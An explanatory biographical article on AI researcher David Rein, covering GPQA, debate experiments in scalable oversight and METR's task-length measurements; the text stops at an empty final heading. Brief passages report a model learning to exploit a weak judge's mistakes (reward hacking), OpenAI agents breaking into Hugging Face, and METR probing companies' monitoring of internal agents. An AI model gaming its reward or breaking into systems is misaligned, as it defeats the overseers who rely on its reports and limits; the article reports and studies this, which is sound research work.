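# David Rein: from scalable oversight research at NYU to measuring AI capabilities at METR

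## Who is David Rein, and what path led to METR?

David Rein is an AI researcher at METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to take many steps towards a goal. Before joining METR, Rein worked at the language-model company Cohere and then did research at New York University (NYU). Most of Rein's published work since 2023 deals with how people can find out what an AI system can do, and whether to trust its answers, once its work becomes hard for them to check.

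Rein is best known for two projects. At NYU, Rein was first author of GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to compare AI systems) made up of graduate-level science questions. Tim Scarfe told listeners in an interview he hosted that every major AI lab uses it, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. At METR, Rein and 24 co-authors wrote a 2025 paper on time horizons, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said in episode *47* (2026) that he thought this paper was probably the best known of Rein's projects among people who worry about existential risk from AI. In reply, Rein first credited Thomas Kwa and Ben West, who led the paper.

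### Duke University

Rein studied computer science and mathematics as an undergraduate at Duke University in North Carolina. According to Duke's *Machine Learning Pipeline* (2018), he and two other students, Dima Fayyad and Sean Holt, spent ten weeks working on tools for analysing electronic medical records across many computers at once. Their test case was processing the language in clinical notes about premature babies who were failing to grow. In a comment on his Duke profile page, *David Rein*, he said he came away "more confident that I want to pursue data science research" and could imagine doing graduate research after college.

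In 2019 Rein began working with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke who studies game theory, the mathematical study of how people respond to one another's choices. Conitzer's 2022 CV lists degrees and years for several other undergraduates but not for Rein, so the date and title of Rein's degree remain unconfirmed.

The work with Conitzer led to a paper at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with Rein as third of five authors. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from American college admissions. Most colleges want a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Many applicants now take both and send only the better result. The college can't tell a student who hid a bad score from one who took a single test because their school required it. If no applicant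 had a legitimate reason for a missing score, the college could reject every incomplete application.

In their small example, each score is either high or low. Going by its past records, the college would like to accept everyone with a high SAT score, as well as students who took only the ACT and did well, and to reject students with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But once applicants know the rule, the students it wants to reject leave out their SAT scores and look the same as those who took only the ACT and did well. The college has to accept both groups or neither. With the proportions in the example, the rule with the fewest errors rejects both, so students who did well on the only test they took are rejected because others can hide a low SAT score.

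In the general version, a classifier *f* labels each record 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The notation *x* → *x′* means that an applicant whose full record is *x* could submit *x′* by leaving entries blank. The classifier is "truthful" if *f(x)* ≥ *f(x′)* whenever *x* → *x′*, meaning that hiding entries never turns a rejection into an acceptance. An applicant who can leave out one entry and then another can also leave out both at once, so for any classifier, some truthful classifier makes the same decisions that the original makes when applicants game it. The college therefore loses no accuracy by considering only truthful classifiers.

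Krishnaswamy and colleagues built three methods on this footing:

- MINCUT turns the problem into cutting a network in two, with accepted records on one side and rejected records on the other. Accepting a record costs the share of the population who have that record and should be rejected, and rejecting it costs the share who should be accepted. Any cut that rejects *x* while accepting *x′* costs infinity. The cheapest cut is the most accurate classifier possible, provided the college knows the true distribution of applicants. With a limited sample the method can overfit, and it has no settled answer for records unlike those in the sample.
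- Hill-climbing trains a set of ordinary classifiers. Each one looks at particular features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them, and the applicant gets the most favourable verdict on offer. The authors prove that every truthful classifier can take this form.
- The last method modifies logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted features, so that every feature value and every weight is positive. Reporting a feature can then only help.

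On several real data sets, hill-climbing was the most reliable method when there were few features. MINCUT and the modified regression did better when many of those few features were categorical rather than continuous, and the regression did best when there were many features. All this assumes that the college's historical records, which serve as training data, are truthful. That assumption fails if earlier applicants were already dropping their bad scores.

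The *David Rein* author page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists the paper with Conitzer alongside GPQA and the METR papers. This is the main evidence that the Duke student and the METR researcher are the same person. Such bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name, but the match is plausible here because the Duke student was already working on machine learning and language processing and wanted a research career.

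Two other early papers on the list are probably Rein's, but the attribution rests on dblp alone. Both concern age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. One, from 2020, is about detecting images that contain signs of the disease, partly with sound-analysis features of the kind used in speech recognition. The other, from 2021, is about marking out drusen, small deposits under the retina that often come with the disease, in scans with wide gaps between the slices. The two papers share six authors, including Rein, and Conitzer's group had no part in either. A mix-up is more likely because there is another David Rein, the health researcher David B. Rein.

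### Cohere and New York University

Rein joined Cohere, a Toronto start-up, early in the company's life and helped train its large language models. Rein's GitHub profile lists the job without dates. It came before the research at NYU, whose first papers appeared in November 2023.

Rein went to NYU to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, in Sam Bowman's circle. Bowman earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2016 for work on early neural-network models of text, and later became an associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science at NYU. Bowman was the senior author on Rein's academic research on overseeing AI. By the time those papers came out, Bowman had been on leave since the summer of 2022 and was spending most working hours at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, leading a research group on alignment and evaluation.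 Bowman still advised research at NYU and, according to the Foresight Institute's biographical page *Samuel Bowman*, led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024.

Much of the group's work concerned scalable oversight, the problem of checking and correcting AI work that the human overseer could not do or judge unaided. The term also covers the methods proposed for it, and "scalable" refers to the hope that a method will keep working as the models improve. A homeowner who pays an electrician to rewire a house faces a similar problem. The homeowner can flick the switches to confirm that the lights work, but can't judge by looking whether the cables behind the plaster are safe, and the electrician, who is best placed to know, has a reason to call the job finished. A language model that writes a long program or analyses a body of medical evidence can put its user in the same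 position. The homeowner might bring in a second electrician to argue against the first, which is roughly the idea behind debate, the oversight method that Rein helped to test in two studies, published in 2023 and 2024.

By Rein's account, this problem led to a career in evaluations. In the interview with Scarfe, which Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating* (2026) dates to 4 May 2026, Scarfe asked when existing ways of evaluating AI had come to seem inadequate. Rein pointed to scalable oversight, the problem of how users can trust a model's output on tasks that take a long time or require expertise they lack. According to The Transcript Desk, Rein said that thinking about this was a major motivation for GPQA and "what really got me started on evaluations". Consistent with that account, Rein's profile on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face,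 *David Rein*, lists language-model evaluation and scalable oversight as interests alongside "careful data collection projects", and a benchmark such as GPQA is primarily a large data-collection project.

Julian Michael, a co-author of GPQA and both debate papers, is the most frequent collaborator in this period. Michael came to NYU after a doctorate on data-driven theories of language, and was a postdoc under Bowman from 2022 to 2024, according to *Julian Michael*, an entry in the user-written encyclopedia IQ.wiki. Michael's research had involved gathering human judgements at scale since the doctorate, which included ways to crowdsource annotations of sentence structure. Michael describes an interest in debate as a way to train and evaluate models, and in harder evaluations for scalable oversight, giving GPQA as the example. After NYU, Michael ran the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab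 at the data company Scale AI, then moved to Meta in mid-2025 to work on safety, evaluation and alignment.

### METR

Rein's move to METR has no announced date, but it most likely happened in the second half of 2024. In June 2024 Rein's GitHub profile still read "alignment research at NYU", though people are slow to update profiles, so Rein may already have moved. The second debate paper, with Michael and Samuel Arnesen, followed in September. In March 2025 METR's researchers published two papers that Rein co-wrote. One was the paper on time horizons, and the other was HCAST, a suite of software tasks for testing agents, on which Rein was first author. Work on both must have begun some time earlier. In May 2024, according to its *Updates*, METR was advertising for machine-learning engineers and researchers to build new tests of AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI systems.

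METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and is pronounced "meter". The organisation began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Beth Barnes started with Paul Christiano. It became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. Barnes had also worked on oversight before moving to evaluations. At OpenAI, Barnes assessed scalable oversight techniques and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to LawZero's *Beth Barnes*. Moving from Bowman's circle to METR was therefore only a small change of subject.

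For most of its history METR measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research without human help. In 2023 the organisation promoted the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow, and many companies have since adopted such policies. These policies depend on accurate measurements, which is one reason a nonprofit would spend years working out how to test agents well.

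More recently, METR has also begun to study whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. In 2026, its staff tested new models before their release, reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own systems, and probed the monitoring that OpenAI uses on its internal agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony to the US Senate about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A capability score does little to settle these newer questions, because an agent that is able to do harm may never try, or may be caught at once if it does.

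Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large institutional grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It does accept access to their models and a lot of free use, which it needs for its research. METR therefore depends on these companies, but in a narrower way than if they gave it grants. A company that disliked METR's findings could make the next study more expensive or harder to carry out, but it could not cut anyone's salary.

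Rein has so far worked mostly on the capability side, and Filan introduced Rein on AXRP as a researcher who focuses on evaluating what agents can do. Besides HCAST and the time-horizon paper, Rein and three co-authors wrote a 2025 study of how AI tools affected the productivity of experienced software developers. On the newer side, METR reported in March 2026 that a staff member, whom the news aggregator TraeAI identifies as Rein in *David Rein*, had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In November 2026 METR listed Rein among its technical staff.

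## What did Rein study at NYU?

At NYU, Rein studied how someone who knows less can get true answers from someone who knows more. GPQA provided questions on which that gap in knowledge was wide and had been measured. The two other studies tested debate as a way to get true answers despite the gap.

### How Rein's team built GPQA

Researchers testing an oversight method need questions that the overseers can't answer but whose answers someone else can check. Such questions are hard to find. A question doesn't test oversight if a careful amateur can look up the answer. If even experts can't agree on the answer, researchers can't tell whether the method worked.

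*GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (2023), on which Rein is first of eight authors, was an attempt to buy such questions from specialists. The writers had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards them. Each question went through the same steps:

1. An expert wrote a question with four possible answers and explained the correct one.
2. Another expert in the same field tried to answer it, then read the explanation and commented.
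3. The writer revised the question.
4. A further expert in the field answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, tried it. They could search the web freely but could not ask an AI chatbot, and they had to spend at least 15 minutes.

Writers earned bonuses when experts got a question right and when non-experts got it wrong, so easy or muddled questions earned them less. The people answering also earned bonuses for accuracy, which mattered most for the non-experts because their low scores would mean little if they had given up early. In a later post, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, Rein wrote that the non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because the bonuses were large. Rein put the cost of the dataset at about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, with experts earning almost $100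 an hour.

The team collected 546 questions. The main set contains the 448 that at least one of the two experts answered correctly and at least one of the three non-experts got wrong. For the 198-question Diamond set, both experts had to answer correctly, and no more than one non-expert could. According to Rein's post, a question could still qualify if one expert got it wrong through a clear, demonstrable mistake.

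Across the full collection, experts agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later acknowledged or described making a mistake, and discounting those mistakes raises the figure to 74%. Non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the GPQA paper's tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 39%.

The gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts makes the set useful for oversight. Suppose non-experts' accuracy rises from 34% to 50% when a researcher gives them a new aid, such as a pair of AI systems that argue about each question. Experts score 65%, so the aid has closed 16 of 31 points, or about half the gap. (Measured against the 74% figure, it has closed 16 of 40.) The adviser in such a test must sometimes be wrong. If it were right on nearly every question, people could score well by copying its answers,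 and the researcher wouldn't learn whether they could catch a false one.

### From oversight test to capability score

Developers used GPQA for a simpler purpose, as a single measure of how well a model handles hard science. Leading companies began to report Diamond scores when they released models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared those scores with results from its own runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported 86.4% and Epoch measured 84.8%, a difference smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points.

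Scores rose quickly. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent tester's leaderboard, GPT-3.5 scored 31%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50% and GPT-5 scored 86%. As of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 95.45%, or all but nine of the 198 questions, and the next 19 models were within four points. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations. Rein, for a different reason, has come to think that hard exam questions leave much of what agents lack untested.

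Saturation matters less for the original purpose, because a non-expert still can't check a claim about quantum channels by searching for half an hour, no matter how many models now get it right.

### Are the answers right?

When experts disagree on a question, the answer marked correct may be wrong. After GPQA's release, critics on Twitter pointed to a faulty physics question and doubted the whole set. Rein replied that up to about a third of the questions in the full collection might contain errors, or 26% after excluding cases where the experts acknowledged their own mistakes.

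Rein denied that this made the benchmark useless. If 74% of the questions are sound, 74% can serve as a ceiling, and a model that moves from 40% to 60% has still improved at science. This assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the answer key on the faulty ones. Above 74%, further gains would increasingly come from predicting the writers' mistakes.

The disputed question shows how they might do that. It described quantum states in mathematical terms that apply to processes acting on states, and one of its formulas was wrong. An expert noticed the wording only after the single round of revision, so it stayed in. Even so, a physicist told Rein that general mathematical conditions were enough to confirm the answer marked correct.

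Rein estimated that 74% to 100% of the questions in the Diamond set were sound and guessed, without a measurement to back it up, that the true share was near the top of that range. Later scores mostly favour the guess. If 26% of Diamond questions had no correct option, a model that knew all the science and guessed on the faulty questions would average about 80%, but the best models score 95%. Either faulty questions are much rarer than 26%, or their faults are predictable, or models have seen the answers in training, since the questions have been public since 2023, and leaderboard scores aren't enough to tell which.

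*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives a more direct statistical estimate. It looked for questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the marked one, and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%), against 4.6% of all the questions it analysed. A flag doesn't prove an error, because GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to look plausible and a strong model may choose one. Still, a handful of doubtful answers could easily reverse the order of two models at 94% and 95%, since each question is worth half a point, though it would hardly affect a comparison between models at 50% and 80%.

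### Debate, and two failures to find a benefit

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If they are, training a system to win debates should also teach it to tell the truth.

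Bowman's group had already tried this with human writers and judges, without success. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. They did best when they also saw short quotations the writers had picked, and adding the arguments brought no clear gain.

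One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, judges with the story and quotations got 74.8% right. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments got 72.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

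### Human debaters and a hidden story

Rein's first debate study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used questions from the same source but hid the story from the judge altogether. Rein is third of the paper's seven authors, and the first three share equal credit.

Each debate was about a science fiction story, on average about 28,000 characters long, which only the debaters could read in full. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. Because the stories were fictional and obscure, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied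 Jewish legal argument for six years.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions, and gave a probability for each answer at every turn. The judge's score was

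S = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, but being 90% sure of the wrong one after the same two rounds costs −3.42. Over many debates, judges do best by stating what they actually believe and stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

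The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before the same kind of judge. Each consultant was randomly assigned to defend the right answer or the wrong one, and got twice the space per turn to make up for the missing opponent. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings. Raters who can't tell true answers from false ones will reward a model for sounding right.

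| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate (GPT-4) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy (GPT-4) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

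GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. That explains much of why AI consultancy looked so good, and the researchers expected the advantage to vanish as models became more persuasive. The mistakes in human debates also gave them some hope, because better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of them. The honest debater had missed useful evidence in 46% of these mistakes, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%, either after a single round or straight after a change of mind. But better debaters would also be better at defending the wrong answer, and the study can't show which effect would be larger.

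The evidence for the ten-point result is only modest (p = 0.04). The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the pool of debaters changed in between. The team ran partial checks for this.

Michael and colleagues gave several reasons why their results differed from the earlier failures. Their judges could question the debaters, and there could always be another round in which an opponent exposed a debater's lie. The hidden story probably mattered most, since judges in the earlier experiments could skim the text themselves and had less need of anyone's arguments. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with an easier baseline, an adviser who was wrong half the time, whereas Parrish and colleagues compared it with reading alone.

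### Training models to win debates

The human study did not show what would happen if a model practised debating until it got good at it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) studied this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the hidden stories, but the debater was now a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

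Before retraining, the judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The team therefore retrained it on human judgements from earlier debates and consultancies, so that its stated confidence better matched its accuracy. They also initially trained Llama on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

Then the model debated copies of itself. At each of its turns, the team sampled two alternative speeches and played out the debate from both. A speech's reward *r* was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side. The rewards for two alternative speeches, A and B, set a target for how strongly the model should prefer A:

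P(A over B) = σ(7 × (*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. If speech A leaves the judge 80% confident and speech B leaves the judge 60% confident, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 61% and 60%, it is about 52%. This version therefore kept information about the margin, while ordinary preference training records only which speech won. The debaters' training never used the correct answers.

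Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The same procedure made consultants more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with consultants 36% of the time before training and about half the time after it. Trained debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while trained consultants repeated themselves and appeared to quote less.

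Arnesen and colleagues then tested two tougher versions of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. Averaged over the stages of training, judges got 68% right with a single consultant. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75%, and real debate gave 77%. So seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides, without any rebuttal. Judges were also as accurate in one-round debates, where neither debater could reply, as in two-round ones.

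This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's lies. Either these small models couldn't rebut each other properly or the judge ignored their rebuttals. The authors suggest that an opponent may help during training, because an argument without evidence looks worse next to one that has it. A four-point gain on one kind of reading test is weak evidence for a general method of oversight, but earlier work that trained models to debate found no significant gain.

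### What later experiments add

The judges in both of Rein's studies started with no opinion, but real overseers often have one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also removed the hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies, and its only advantages over the judges were greater knowledge and skill at arguing. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while the accuracy of those who heard a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, the nine-point difference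 in final accuracy is a fairer measure than the 16-point rise. Debate corrected some people but did not make them reliable, since 57.6% is not far above chance.

The results were mixed when AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Much of the disagreement between these experiments is probably due to differences in how well the judges could do alone. Judges who couldn't see the story started at about 50%, and almost any honest quotation helped them. The readers in the second Parrish experiment already got about 75% right without arguments, and these two AI judges about 85%. Debate can help such judges less, and a clever false argument can talk them out of correct answers. The choice of comparison matters too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy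 can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, so a method can beat consultancy and still be no better than leaving the judge alone.

Google DeepMind ran the experiment closest to the use Rein's co-authors had in mind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The team then trained the same model to also criticise its own solutions for the judge. The judge resisted exploitation for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

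This fits the suggestion by Arnesen and colleagues that an opponent is most useful during training. Rebuttal also played a bigger part than in their experiment, since the critic had no rival answer to defend and could help the judge only by finding fault. But the critic needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

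## What has Rein helped to measure at METR?

At METR, Rein has mostly worked with tasks whose difficulty is measured by how long they take someone who already has the skills, whereas GPQA's questions are hard because few people know enough to answer them. For Rein's HCAST suite, METR paid people to complete computer tasks and timed them. Most of the longer tasks in the time-horizon paper came from HCAST. Rein also helped write up a trial that timed experienced programmers doing their own work with and without AI.

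### HCAST: tasks with human times attached

HCAST stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. Each task has written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. The tasks are calibrated against human baselines, which are timed attempts by people with relevant skills. According to the time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), Rein managed the development and collection of the tasks and oversaw the baselining. Joel Becker led the gathering of the baselines, and Megan Kinniment oversaw the creation of many of the tasks.

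Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, which fall into 46 families of similar problems and take people between one minute and 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Four examples give an idea of the range:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
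| Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite part of a tool for testing share trades so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

Rein gave AXRP several reasons for the focus on computing. METR worries most about AI systems speeding up AI research, which would require computing skills. AI companies also put much of their effort into these skills. And it is easier to write a program that checks whether code works than one that checks whether a story is good.

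METR's staff matched people to tasks by hand, according to their expertise. The baseliners were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, without AI tools, while METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people. Rein roughly recalled that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands of dollars and the low hundreds of thousands.

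Of about 460 attempts at the 97 tasks, 286 succeeded and counted towards the human times. Rein explained that METR left out the failures because you can't learn much about a task from them. Someone might fail because METR had misjudged their expertise, or because they got bored. The bonuses also gave people a reason to drop a hard task and move on to one they could finish. But leaving out failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half the attempts at them succeed and the people who finish may be unusually quick. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

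A program scores each attempt from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1, and METR set a success threshold for the others. Automatic scoring makes it cheap to run a model many times, but it excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. HCAST tasks seldom penalize a single mistake, and none involves interacting with another autonomous agent.

The models' average success on the 97 tasks rose from zero for GPT-3 to 23% for the first version of GPT-4, 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% for OpenAI's o3. Models did much worse on longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time on a separate set of tasks that take people less than a minute, but it matched the human standard in only 4% of runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

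Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, though there are exceptions. One HCAST task is to find a fact in a report stored somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1, an earlier OpenAI model, improved from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file name contained "ARA report", and then guessed.

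### From human times to a time horizon

A success rate of 58% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because adding easy ones would raise it. The time-horizon paper instead estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. Rein's contribution was the work on HCAST. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the researchers keep the times of those who succeed.
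2. For each task, the researchers take the geometric mean of these times. With two times, that is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half. Some people take many times longer than others, and the geometric mean stops them from dominating the result.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times as an agent, and every run counts as a success or a failure.
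4. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the function from the debate-training study that turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimate *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, as the drop in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) each time the human time doubles. The researchers give each task from a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n* so that large families don't dominate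 the fit.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.6, a value made up for this example. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the predicted chance of success is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is about 23%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, or 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The gap is similar for the real models, whose 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

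The formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for models hardly changes for tasks between two and 30 minutes long.

Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using only that year's models. To extend it back to 2019, the team needed tasks that much weaker models could sometimes do, so they wrote 66 that take people between one and 30 seconds. One task is to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right answer is "credentials.txt". METR staff provided the human times, using a web app that could time such short actions accurately.

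With these tasks included, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In the revised version of the paper, o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the best models' horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had reported this doubling time in March as seven months. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. If the trend continued and also held for real software work, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

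A model's time horizon also depends on which people the researchers time. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix a few problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held more widely, a job at the limit of a model with a one-hour horizon might take a maintainer only three to 12 minutes. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that people who know a project well have the least to gain from using an agent.

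### A trial with experienced developers

METR's productivity trial studied such people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and Nate Rush designed and led the trial. Rein contributed substantially to writing the paper and framing its results.

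The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR paid them $150 an hour for the work. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they reported how long the task had taken, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

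Setting the list of jobs before the coin flip was important. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can increase both without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

The developers finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with the 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and the 54 machine-learning researchers 38%.

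The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. They could tell long jobs from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The 19% comes from a regression:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F*

*T* is the actual time, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coin flips happened to allow AI on slightly harder jobs, and including *F* corrects for this. The estimate of β is about 0.17, which means jobs took about 19% longer with AI (e^0.17 ≈ 1.19). Without the correction, the average time was 34% longer with AI.

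Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, checking the model's output and waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Their projects have high standards for style, tests and documentation, and much of what a maintainer knows about the code is not written down where a model can read it. A later METR study, listed in METR's *Notes* for March 2026, found a similar problem on a popular benchmark of real software fixes. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests.

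### Objections to the trial

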